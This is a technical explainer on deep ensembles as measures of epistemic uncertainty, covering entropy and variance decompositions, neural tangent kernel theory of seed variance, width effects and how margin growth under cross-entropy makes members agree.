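# Deep ensembles as a measure of uncertainty, and how training can make their members agree

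## What a deep ensemble is and how its disagreement is measured

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks, called members, that have the same architecture and are trained independently on the same data from different random seeds. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' predictions. A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into a prediction by passing it through layers of simple units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, until the predictions fit the examples. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices of a training run, chiefly the starting weights and the order of the data.

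Averaging the members' predictions improves accuracy, and practitioners also use disagreement between members to detect uncertainty. When members disagree about an input, practitioners take this as a sign that the training data did not determine the answer, and they can hand the case to a person or collect more examples. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and collecting more data does not remove it. For example, tossing a fair coin many times reduces epistemic uncertainty about its bias, but the aleatoric uncertainty about the next toss remains.

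People who treat disagreement between members as a sign of ignorance usually also treat agreement as a sign of knowledge, which is a less reliable inference. The members share an architecture, a data set and a training procedure. They may agree either because the data allow only one answer or because the training procedure leads every run to the same answer even though the data allow several.

### The recipe

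Averaging neural networks is an old idea, but Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, were by their own account the first to study it as a way of estimating uncertainty. Their method first requires that the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, be a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected score is best exactly when the network reports the true probabilities. Most classifiers already meet this condition because they are usually trained with cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

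Regression, the prediction of a number, needs a change. The usual squared error trains a network to output one number with no spread around it. In the recipe the network outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and training minimises

$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)},$$

which is, up to a constant, the negative log-likelihood of the observed value $y$ under a Gaussian. A larger variance softens the penalty for a miss but raises the first term, so widening pays only where misses are large.

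To build a deep ensemble, one trains $M$ networks independently and in parallel, each with its own random starting weights and its own shuffling of the data. The recommended default is $M = 5$. Every member trains on the whole data set, so the members differ only in their random seed. Many older ensemble methods instead gave each member a bootstrap sample, drawn from the data with replacement. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that using bootstrap samples made their results worse.

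The original recipe also had an optional step, adversarial training, which adds a copy of each example shifted slightly in a direction that raises the loss. It helped on some data sets and not on others, and the definition used by Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, leaves it out. At prediction time the ensemble's output is the plain average of the members' probabilities,

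$$\bar p = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \cdots + p_M}{M},$$

where $p_m$ stands for the probabilities that member $m$ gives to the possible answers for an input.

For regression this average is a mixture of Gaussians, which the recipe replaces by a single Gaussian with the same mean and variance.

The original tests mainly compared deep ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout, which obtains several predictions from one network by randomly switching off units on each pass. On nearly all of ten regression data sets, ensembles of five networks equalled or beat dropout in likelihood, though their point predictions sometimes had larger errors. On the Energy data, the ensemble's negative log-likelihood was 1.38 against 1.99 for dropout (lower is better), but its root mean squared error was 2.09 against 1.66. On ImageNet, which contains more than a million labelled photographs, going from one network to five cut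 the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1% and the negative log-likelihood from 0.959 to 0.809. Ten networks lowered them only slightly further, to 18.7% and 0.789.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested an ensemble on a kind of input absent from training, by training it on handwritten digits and then showing it letters. As they added members, the averaged prediction on letters became less certain, and it did so faster than with dropout. The members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. However, they plotted the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction, which does not isolate disagreement between members.

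They also trained five networks on squared error to predict the release year of songs, and used only the spread of the networks' answers as an error bar. Intervals that should have contained 80% of the true values contained 20%. Some of that shortfall is unavoidable, because the spread between predicted means doesn't include the noise in the data.

### Splitting total uncertainty in two

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) gave two ways of making the split, one for variance and one for entropy, in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*. They worked with Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over weights instead of one fixed set of weights. A deep ensemble uses its $M$ members in place of draws from that distribution.

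For regression, the law of total variance gives

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}[y \mid x]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \big(\mu_m(x)-\bar\mu(x)\big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Here $\bar\mu$ is the average of the predicted means. If one member predicts 2 and another 4, each with variance 1, the aleatoric part is 1, the epistemic part is 1, and the total is 2.

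For classification the currency is entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, where $c$ runs over the classes. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 for a certain prediction and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for an even split between two classes. The total is the entropy of the averaged prediction, the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the members, and the difference between them is the mutual information:

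$$\text{MI}(x) = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m).$$

The name comes from information theory: in the Bayesian version the quantity is the expected drop in uncertainty about the label if one learned which weights were right. For an ensemble it is also a direct measure of disagreement, since it equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another) between each member's prediction and the ensemble's. Two members and two classes are enough to show how it behaves:

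| Members' probabilities for class A | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The first three ensembles have the same average prediction, 0.5, and the same total uncertainty, 0.69 nats. In the first row, the members make fairly confident but opposing predictions, so 0.37 nats of the total count as epistemic. In the second, both members predict 0.5, so all of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric.

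Separating epistemic uncertainty from the total is useful when choosing which data to collect next. Depeweg and colleagues fitted a noisy curve with 750 points, many at the centre and the edges and few in between. Epistemic uncertainty was highest where points were scarce and new data would help, but total uncertainty did not identify those regions.

In the third row of the table, two members weakly favour different classes and produce almost no mutual information. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) lists this as a known defect of the measure, which understates disagreement between predictions that are diffuse but distinct. Wimmer and colleagues (2023), as summarised in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), also showed that mutual information is not at its highest under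 complete ignorance. One alternative averages the divergence over all pairs of members, but this average has no upper limit, and a single near-zero probability can dominate it.

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) points out that the variance split and the earlier measure track each other loosely when every member's prediction is close to Gaussian with roughly constant variance, but diverge when predictions have several peaks or heavy tails. Gillis and Trappenberg call the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either, depending on the model class and the features. In the second row of the table, for example, two members may both predict 0.5 because the classes overlap there or because neither run learned anything about that region. The formula counts the uncertainty as noise in both cases.

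Seeds are only one source of variation. A different training set would also have changed the predictions, but an ensemble trained on one fixed data set doesn't measure that variation. Jain and Bates measured the two sources separately by training whole ensembles on randomly reweighted versions of the data. On two collections of photographs, a set of skin-lesion images and a set of news articles, the part due to the data was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the part due to the seeds. An ordinary deep ensemble reproduced the seed part well, giving values 0.83 to 0.94 times as large and ranking the test inputs in nearly the same order. Jain and Bates think this explains why ensembles succeed, since seeds account for most of an estimator that provably converges to the correct answer as the amount of data grows. The proof assumes that the model class contains the truth and that the data can determine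 the weights, and they concede that both assumptions look doubtful for deep networks. The result also raises a concern, because if most of the measured uncertainty comes from randomness in training, a change in the training procedure can shrink it without any change in the data.

### Margin and overtraining

Longer training is the change that matters most here, and describing it requires two terms, logit and margin. A logit is a network's raw score for a class, before a formula turns the scores into probabilities. With two classes, the probability of the correct one is $1/(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is the correct class's logit minus the other class's logit. With more classes, the margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the wrong classes. A positive margin means a correct classification, and a member's training margin is the smallest margin over all its training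 examples.

Enlarging a network's weights can raise its margin without changing any of its decisions. Lyu and Li (2019) remove this effect in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* by using the normalised margin. In many networks without bias terms (constants added inside a layer), multiplying all weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. Dividing the training margin by the $L$-th power of the length of the weight vector therefore gives a number that does not change when the weights are rescaled.

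For example, suppose inputs have two features, with class A at (1, 1) and class B at (−1, −1), and the network's logit is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ for A and always 0 for B. Suppose also that one seed gives the weights (3, 0) and another gives (0, 3), so each member uses one feature and ignores the other. Both classify the training data correctly with margin 3, or a probability of 0.95 for the right class, and both have normalised margin 3/3 = 1. Tripling the weights would raise the margin to 9 and leave the normalised margin at 1.

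Overtraining means continuing to train after every training example is classified correctly. It still changes the weights because cross-entropy never reaches zero. At margin 3 the loss is still 0.049, and a larger margin always lowers it. When Lyu and Li trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, the normalised margin was still rising slowly after 10,000 passes through the data. In the toy case, every further step adds the same amount to both weights because both training inputs lie on the same diagonal. Once each weight has grown by 6, the members' weights are (9, 6) and (6, 9). Both members then have margin 15 and normalised margin 1.39, close to the largest possible value of 1.41.

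The new input (1, −1/3) has a first feature that points to A and a second that points, more weakly, to B, and no training example shows which feature to trust. Before the extra training, the members gave A probabilities of 0.95 and 0.27, with a mutual information of 0.28 nats. Afterwards they give 0.999 and 0.95, and the mutual information falls to 0.015, although the training data contain no new information about this input. The members still don't agree on every input. On (1, −1), which is at right angles to the training data, their logits stay at 3 and −3 however long training lasts. The example shows that growing margins can remove disagreement without any gain in knowledge, though a two-weight model can't prove that this happens in deep networks.

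### Different weights, same function

Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, use the term functional collapse for the extreme case, in which members have different weights but compute nearly the same function, even on inputs unlike the training data. Agreement on familiar inputs is not evidence of collapse, because well-trained members should agree where data are plentiful. Collapse is harmful on inputs for which the training data do not determine the prediction.

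Networks with different weights can compute the same function in at least two ways. The first is that their hidden units can be in a different order. Consider a network with two hidden units, $f(x) = 3\,r(2x) + 1\,r(-x)$, where $r$ keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Its weights, listed with the incoming ones first, are (2, −1, 3, 1). Swapping the two hidden units gives (−1, 2, 1, 3), and the function is the same for every $x$. Yet the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 for lists pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, is only 0.13. A layer with $n$ hidden units has $n!$ such orderings. The second way is scaling, since doubling a unit's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight also leaves the output unchanged.

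So comparing weights cannot establish that an ensemble is diverse. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) measures both the cosine similarity of the weights and the rate at which members' predictions differ, on familiar, shifted and foreign inputs. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports members that "differ in weights yet implement nearly the same function". Neither measurement shows why members agree. They may agree because of large margins, because they share most of their weights, or because the architecture admits few different solutions, and evidence for one of these causes does not support the others.

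### Yardsticks for the estimates

Researchers can't observe the true uncertainty of a prediction, so they judge estimates of it indirectly. One measure is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of minus the log of the probability given to the true answer, where lower is better. If one member gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, they score 0.11 and 2.30, an average of 1.20. The ensemble of the two gives it 0.5 and scores 0.69. An ensemble's NLL is never worse than the average NLL of its members, and it is strictly better whenever they give the true answer different probabilities.

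Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. If 80 of 100 predictions made with 90% confidence are right, that bin has a gap of 0.10. The result depends on the choice of bins. A useless model can also have a low ECE, because a forecaster who gives the overall frequency of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but never distinguishes wet days from dry ones.

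The remaining metrics measure how well an uncertainty score detects out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random out-of-distribution input receives a higher score than a random in-distribution one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The false-positive rate at 95% recall is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of out-of-distribution inputs, so lower is better. The score can be the total entropy, the mutual information or the confidence of a single network, and results for one score do not carry over to another.

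A method can do well on one measure and badly on another. Laurent and colleagues compared deep ensembles with the Laplace approximation, which puts a Gaussian around the weights of one trained network. They trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and used pictures of house numbers as the foreign inputs. The Laplace approximation had a lower calibration error than the deep ensemble, 1.4% against 2.3%, but it was worse at detecting foreign inputs, with a false-positive rate at 95% recall of 40.6% against 16.1%.

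## Theory of why different random seeds give different predictions

If a network has more weights than there are training examples, many settings of the weights usually fit the data perfectly but give different predictions on other inputs. The seed selects one of these settings by setting the initial weights. Gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, reaches different final weights when it starts from different initial ones. How much of the network's initial function remains after training depends on the loss, the network's width (the number of units in its hidden layers) and how much the hidden layers change during training. For a linear model trained on squared error, this amount can be calculated exactly.

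### What squared-error training leaves in place

Suppose a model predicts $f(x) = \phi(x)\cdot w$, where $\phi(x)$ is a list of $p$ fixed features of the input and $w$ is the list of weights. Let the rows of a matrix $\Phi$ hold the features of $n$ training examples, with $n < p$ and no row redundant, and let $y$ hold the targets. The gradient of the squared error $\tfrac12\|\Phi w - y\|^2$ is $\Phi^\top(\Phi w - y)$, which is a weighted sum of the rows of $\Phi$. Every step therefore moves the weights only in directions that the training examples span. From a start $w_0$, gradient descent with small steps converges to

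$$w_\infty = \Phi^\top(\Phi\Phi^\top)^{-1}y + (I-P)\,w_0,$$

where $P$ projects onto the span of the training examples. The term with $y$ is the shortest weight vector that fits the data, and it is the same for every seed. The term with $w_0$ is the part of the start at right angles to all the training examples, and no step ever changes it.

If the starting weights are independent Gaussian draws with variance $s^2$, the variance between members at an input $x$ is $s^2\|(I-P)\phi(x)\|^2$. It is zero at the training inputs and large where the features of $x$ have little in common with the training inputs' features. The formula does not depend on training time, so once the model fits the data, further training does not change the variance.

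The same two members, with starting weights (3, 0) and (0, 3), can instead be trained on the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) using squared error with targets 1 and −1. Training can move their weights only parallel to (1, 1), and they stop at (2, −1) and (−1, 2). At the input (1, −1/3), the members predict 3 and −1 before training and 2.33 and −1.67 after it, so their predictions stay 4 apart. Their logits also stayed 4 apart under cross-entropy, but both kept growing, which pushed the two probabilities together.

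This persistence requires plain gradient descent. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at each step, including the part that the data do not affect, so a linear model trained with it reaches the same solution from every seed.

### When an ensemble samples from a Bayesian posterior

Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over weights, and conditions it on the data to obtain a posterior. In the linear model, with a Gaussian prior of variance $s^2$ on each weight and noiseless targets, the posterior has mean $\Phi^\top(\Phi\Phi^\top)^{-1}y$ and covariance $s^2(I-P)$. The trained weights $w_\infty$ have exactly this distribution. Matthews and colleagues established this equivalence, and *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) restates it for a linear model with more weights than examples, noiseless targets, starting weights drawn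 from the prior, and gradient descent run to convergence. Under those conditions, each member is one draw from the posterior, and the spread between members is the posterior uncertainty.

When observations are noisy, an ordinary deep ensemble needs two additions. Each member needs its own random noise in the targets and a penalty on the distance from its own starting weights, as in the objective that *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) uses.

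The equivalence also depends on the same features determining both how the model varies before training and how it learns. This is true of linear models but not of deep networks.

### The neural tangent kernel

The tool for extending the linear argument to networks is the neural tangent kernel, a function of two inputs that measures how strongly training on one of them moves the prediction at the other. Writing $\theta$ for all the weights of the network, its definition is

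$$\Theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

A small gradient step on an example $x'$ changes the prediction at $x$ in proportion to the error at $x'$ times the kernel $\Theta(x,x')$. In an ordinary network, the kernel depends on the random initial weights and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues showed that, with a suitable scaling of the weights, the kernel approaches a fixed function as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, and stays constant throughout training. In this regime, called lazy training, each weight moves so little that the network behaves like a linear model whose features are its initial gradients.

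Let $X$ and $Y$ be the training inputs and targets, and $f_0$ the network's function before training. In the infinite-width limit, training on squared error to convergence gives

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + Q(x)\,\big(Y - f_0(X)\big), \qquad Q(x) = \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}.$$

After training, the network's output at $x$ is its initial output there plus a correction, which the kernel determines from the initial errors at the training inputs. Suppose there is one training example with target 1, and $Q(x) = 0.5$ at some new input. A member that starts with 0.4 at the training input and 0.8 at the new one ends at 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.1 at the new input. A member that starts with 0.2 and −0.6 ends at −0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.2. Both now predict 1 at the training input, but their gap at the new input has fallen only from 1.4 to 1.3.

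Let $\mathcal K$ be the covariance of the initial function over seeds. The variance between trained members is then

$$\mathcal K(x,x) + Q(x)\,\mathcal K(X,X)\,Q(x)^\top - 2\,Q(x)\,\mathcal K(X,x).$$

In this limit, the spread of predictions across seeds depends on the architecture and on where the training inputs lie, but not on their labels.

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, explain why this distribution is not a Bayesian posterior. It could be one only if $\mathcal K$ and $\Theta$ were multiples of each other, but $\Theta$ equals $\mathcal K$ plus a contribution from the layers before the last. Those layers take part in learning without adding a matching amount of variation to the initial function. Training only the last layer removes the extra contribution and makes each network a posterior sample again, but it leaves the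 earlier layers at their random initial values.

Their remedy keeps all layers trainable and supplies the missing variance by adding to each member a random function that training can't alter. In the infinite-width limit, the modified members are exact samples from the posterior whose prior covariance is $\Theta$. He and colleagues also prove that, with noiseless targets, an ordinary deep ensemble has less variance than this posterior and more than the one obtained by training only the last layer. This result partly supports Wilson and Izmailov's earlier argument that deep ensembles approximate Bayesian averaging, since the ordinary ensemble's variance lies between those of two true posteriors, though it matches neither.

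In a regression on 20 points in two clusters, with members of width 512, the ordinary ensemble was more confident than the wider posterior, and too confident away from the data. He et al. add that nobody can say in general when the more cautious predictions are better, because the prior implied by a network is never quite right, which affects even an exact posterior.

### Two sources of noise at finite width

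At finite width the kernel itself differs from seed to seed. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, therefore separate functional noise, the randomness of the initial function, from kernel noise, the randomness of the initial gradients. Let $Q_{\theta_0}$ be the correction weights from a member's own kernel and $\bar Q$ those from the average kernel. In the linearised model, the trained function is

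$$f(x) = f_0(x) + \bar Q(x)\big(Y - f_0(X)\big) + \big[Q_{\theta_0}(x) - \bar Q(x)\big]\big(Y - f_0(X)\big).$$

The bracket would be zero if all members had the same kernel. Multiplying it out gives one part that acts on the targets and another that acts on the initial function, so the variance has three main components:

| Component | Source | Effect of width $h$ | Pattern in a two-dimensional toy problem |
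|---|---|---|---|
| $V^a$ | Initial function | Approaches the infinite-width variance | Follows distance from the data |
| $V^c$ | Kernel noise acting on the targets | Falls as $1/h$ | Follows angle to the data |
| $V^i$ | Kernel noise acting on the initial function | Falls as $1/h$ | Follows distance and angle |

A covariance term also falls as $1/h$, and the remainder falls as $1/h^2$. Doubling the width halves the kernel's contribution but leaves most of the initial function's contribution. Unlike the infinite-width variance, $V^c$ depends on the labels.

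The derivation covers networks with one hidden layer and assumes that the kernel noise is uncorrelated with the initial function. Only an informal argument extends it to deeper networks. Applying it to ordinary, nonlinear training relies on a conjecture that the kernel changes by order $1/h$ during training, whereas the proven bound is $1/\sqrt h$. On 100-image subsets of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ensembles of 100 linearised networks showed the predicted rates of decay at several depths.

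Kobayashi and colleagues then isolated the two sources in fully trained networks. They removed the functional noise by subtracting each member's initial function from its trained function. They removed the kernel noise by giving all members the same starting weights and adding a different untrained function to each. With 1,000 digits for training and pictures of clothing as foreign inputs, the variance of the standard ensemble detected the clothing with an AUROC of 0.971, compared with 0.937 for the ensemble with only kernel noise and 0.978 for the one with only functional noise. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs for training and house numbers as foreign inputs, the ensemble with only kernel noise did best, at 0.562 against 0.516 for the standard ensemble, although both are near chance. When the foreign inputs were photographs of scenes, the standard ensemble did better than the one with only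 kernel noise, at 0.789 against 0.691.

So neither source is reliably the better signal. But the experiments show that the starting point can matter long after the training loss approaches zero. Subtracting the initial function also improved detection on most foreign data sets for a large convolutional network trained with cross-entropy, a setting for which Kobayashi and colleagues claim no theoretical support. They highlighted gains at a lenient threshold of p < 0.2.

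### Disagreement as the expected effect of more capacity

In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025) argue that the variance between members should not be read as uncertainty. They study random-feature regression, which amounts to training only the outgoing weights of a network's hidden units and leaving the incoming weights at their random values. Each member has $D$ random features and is trained on $N$ examples, with $D > N$, so it can fit the data exactly. Training starts with the outgoing weights at zero and finds the smallest weights that fit the data.

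Their central theorem equates the average of infinitely many such members with the prediction $h_\infty(x)$ of a single, infinitely wide model. Putting $h_\infty(x)$ in place of the members' mean in the formula for their variance gives

$$\operatorname{Var}[h(x)] = \mathbb E\big[(h(x) - h_\infty(x))^2\big],$$

which is the expected squared change in a member's prediction if its capacity grew without limit. If half of a very large ensemble predicts 2 and half predicts 4, the variance of 1 records that an infinitely wide model would predict 3. On this account it does not measure how much the answer would change with more data.

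The two readings don't always conflict. If the features follow a Gaussian process, meaning that their values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, the variance becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}[h(x)] = \frac{\|h_\infty\|_k^2}{D-N-1}\Big(k(x,x) - k_N(x)^\top K^{-1}k_N(x)\Big),$$

where $k$ is the kernel of the random features, $k_N(x)$ lists its values between $x$ and the training inputs, $K$ holds its values among the training inputs, and $\|h_\infty\|_k$ measures the size of the fitted function. The large bracket is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian measure of uncertainty. The ensemble then ranks inputs exactly as the posterior would.

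Dern and colleagues consider Gaussian features unrealistic for networks. A ReLU unit, which outputs $\max(0, \omega\cdot x)$, has only one random number in $\omega$ per input dimension. Enough observations of its outputs at the training inputs can therefore determine its output everywhere, which is not true of a general Gaussian process. In an example with 6 training points and 200 ReLU features, the ensemble variance and the posterior variance differed substantially across the input range.

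The theorem assumes that the features have no very heavy tails and that the training features have full rank, instead of assuming Gaussianity. These assumptions don't seem to be enough to make the members' mean prediction exactly equal to the infinitely wide model's prediction. For example, suppose there is one training example with target 1, and each member has two random features. Each feature is, with equal probability, either 1 at the training input and 0 at the test input, or 2 at both. The infinitely wide model predicts 0.8 at the test input, but the members average 0.65. With ten features they average 0.78. The capacity reading can therefore still be a good approximation for wide members, where this gap is small compared with the spread of the members' predictions.

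The zero start also limits the objection. It eliminates functional noise, so the variance that Dern and colleagues analyse corresponds to the kernel noise $V^c$. In a lazy network with a random initial function, part of the spread remains at infinite width, where there is no more capacity to add, and their argument does not explain that part.

Dern and colleagues tested neural networks on a data set of Californian house prices with 12,000 training examples. Ensembles of three-layer networks of width 256 had nearly the same test error as single larger networks with the same total number of weights. The predictions of large ensembles also came close to those of one large network once the members had enough capacity to fit the data, though the change was less sharp than for random features. These results support the similarity between an ensemble's average and a larger model, but the experiments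 didn't test what the variance between the networks means. On that question, they cite Abe and colleagues, who found across many architectures that ensemble variance correlates with the expected improvement from a larger model.

### Why wider networks can agree more

Lazy training keeps the features fixed, but useful networks generally learn new ones. The maximal update parameterisation (μP) scales the network differently, so that the hidden features change even at infinite width. The lazy scaling sums over $N$ hidden units and divides by $\sqrt N$ to get the output. A sum of $N$ independent random terms of typical size 1 has typical size $\sqrt N$, so the initial output has size about 1 at every width. μP uses a divisor proportional to $N$, so the initial output shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, from about 0.1 at width 100 to 0.01 at width 10,000. Larger training steps compensate for the smaller output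 and keep the features changing.

As width grows, the kernels, which are averages over many units, also approach values that don't depend on the seed, and at infinite width every seed gives the same function. For finite widths, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, calculate that the variance between seeds is proportional to 1/width.

Under squared error, the predictions of networks of any finite width still vary somewhat between seeds. Bordelon and Pehlevan trained 1,000 two-layer networks of width 256 on a single example. The variance at the training input rose briefly and then fell to zero, while the variance at a test input rose to a plateau. Stronger feature learning lowered the plateau. On CIFAR-10, it also reduced the variance of the logits in convolutional networks of width 64. Their derivation is rigorous by the usual standards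 of physics but is not a formal proof, and its leading approximation fails when the number of examples approaches the width.

The variance also decays with width outside μP. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) reports a variance proportional to 1/width in both the feature and lazy regimes. For lazy networks, kernel noise scales this way once one subtracts the initial function, as Bordelon and Pehlevan do in their analysis of the lazy limit. Without that subtraction, the functional noise would remain.

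Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested whether the widths used in practice are large enough for these limits to apply. They trained μP networks of many widths and compared their predictions on individual test points. On CIFAR-5m, a set of 5 million small images, networks of width 128 behaved almost like infinitely wide ones for a full pass through the data. The width required was near 512 for four passes through ImageNet, and about 4,000 for a language model trained on Wikipedia text. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) reports that training curves at different widths lie closer together when feature learning is stronger.

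Vyas and colleagues conclude that realistic networks resemble the feature-learning limit, and the evidence favours it over the lazy limit, in which networks do not learn features. The resemblance is closest early in training and on easy tasks. On ImageNet and text, narrower networks became less like wider ones as training went on. Ensembles of narrow networks also did worse than one wide network, so averaging over seeds did not have the same effect as adding width in these networks, contrary to what Dern and colleagues' theorem would suggest.

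Deep ensembles are usually trained with repeated passes over a fixed data set. In this setting, the variance between seeds at test points still approached zero at large widths when the networks were trained on 200,000 images. On 50,000 images with half the labels wrong, the variance was much larger, and wider ensembles no longer always did better.

These comparisons used test points from the same source as the training data, but the theory also applies to other inputs. In the theory, for a fixed data set and training time, making feature-learning members wider reduces their disagreement on all inputs, including those the data contain no information about.

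## Theory of how training to a large margin can make members agree

Very wide feature-learning networks agree because every seed starts from nearly the same function and follows nearly the same path. Training with cross-entropy can also make members agree at any width, because it keeps enlarging a part of the logit that all members share until the part that differs between seeds hardly affects the probabilities. This provably happens for linear classifiers from every starting point. The theorems for deep networks are much weaker, and in some networks a growing margin makes members disagree more.

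### Why training never reaches a minimum

Suppose a linear classifier can separate the training examples. To simplify the notation, multiply the inputs of the negative class by −1, so that the margin of example $n$ is $w\cdot x_n$. Some weight vector $w_*$ then gives every example a positive margin. At margin $m$ the cross-entropy is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, and its slope is $-1/(1+e^m)$, which is negative at every finite margin.

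Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, use this fact to prove that the training loss has no minimum at any finite weights. The gradient of the total loss is

$$-\sum_n \frac{x_n}{1+e^{w\cdot x_n}},$$

and its inner product with $w_*$ is a sum of strictly negative terms. The gradient is therefore never zero. Gradient descent with small enough steps does drive it towards zero, and it can do so only if every margin grows without limit. The loss then approaches zero while the weight vector becomes infinitely long.

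Squared error behaves differently because a model can hit its targets exactly and stop. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts regression with more weights than it needs, which has a set of finite perfect fits, with separable classification, which has none. In separable classification the weights therefore keep growing, and only their direction can converge.

At large margins the slope is close to $-e^{-m}$, so an example with margin 5 contributes about 148 times as much to the gradient as an example with margin 10. The examples with the smallest margins, called support vectors, eventually determine nearly every step. As the weight vector grows, its starting value becomes small relative to the accumulated steps, and its direction approaches that of a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. In a linear model, only the classifier with the largest normalised margin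 has this form.

### One limit for every start

The main theorem of Soudry and colleagues gives the weights after $t$ steps as

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ w\cdot x_n \ge 1 \text{ for all } n.$$

The vector $\hat w$ is the shortest one that gives every example a margin of at least 1, so its direction has the largest possible normalised margin. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every data set and otherwise grows no faster than $\log\log t$. The theorem holds for any starting point and any sufficiently small step size, and a version for several classes covers almost every separable data set. The theorem requires a loss with an exponential tail, such as cross-entropy. According to later work that Soudry and colleagues cite, losses with polynomial tails do not lead to the maximum-margin direction.

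In an ensemble of such classifiers, the term $\hat w\log t$ is the same for every member. At an input $x$, the logits of members $a$ and $b$ differ by $(\rho_a-\rho_b)\cdot x$, which stays bounded, while the shared term $(\hat w\cdot x)\log t$ grows without limit unless $\hat w\cdot x = 0$. So on almost every input, the members eventually assign probabilities close to 1 to the same class, even if the input looks nothing like the training data.

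A further theorem in the same paper shows that when the support vectors span the training data, $\rho(t)$ converges for almost every data set, and the data determine the component of its limit that lies within their span. Each member keeps its initial component at right angles to the data, as it does under squared error, so the members' logits end up exactly as far apart as they would after squared-error training.

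The direction converges slowly, with an error that falls as $1/\log t$ for almost every data set, while the training loss falls as $1/t$. The probabilities converge faster. If $\hat w\cdot x = a > 0$ and the remainders have converged, the formula implies that the probability of the other class falls as $t^{-a}$, and the mutual information falls at the same rate. Members can therefore give nearly identical predictions long before their weight vectors point in the same direction.

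### An example with two inputs

This illustrative example does not come from the literature. Each member is a linear classifier with the logit $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, trained on two points, (1, 0) with label + and (−1, 0) with label −. Since $x_2$ is zero at both points, the gradient for $w_2$ is always zero, and each member keeps its initial $w_2$, drawn from the normal distribution N(0, 1). The weight $w_1$ starts at 0 in every member and always equals the training margin $m$.

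At the test point (1, 3) the logit is $m + 3w_2$, so a member predicts − if $w_2 < -m/3$. With a learning rate of 1 and the loss averaged over the two examples, each step adds $1/(1+e^m)$ to the margin, so reaching margin $m$ takes about $e^m + m - 1$ steps.

| Training margin | Steps | Share of members voting − at (1, 3) | Chance that five members all vote + | Mutual information of two members with $w_2 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$ |
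|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 25% | 23% | 0.35 |
| 5 | 150 | 4.8% | 78% | 0.042 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.04% | 99.8% | 0.0003 |

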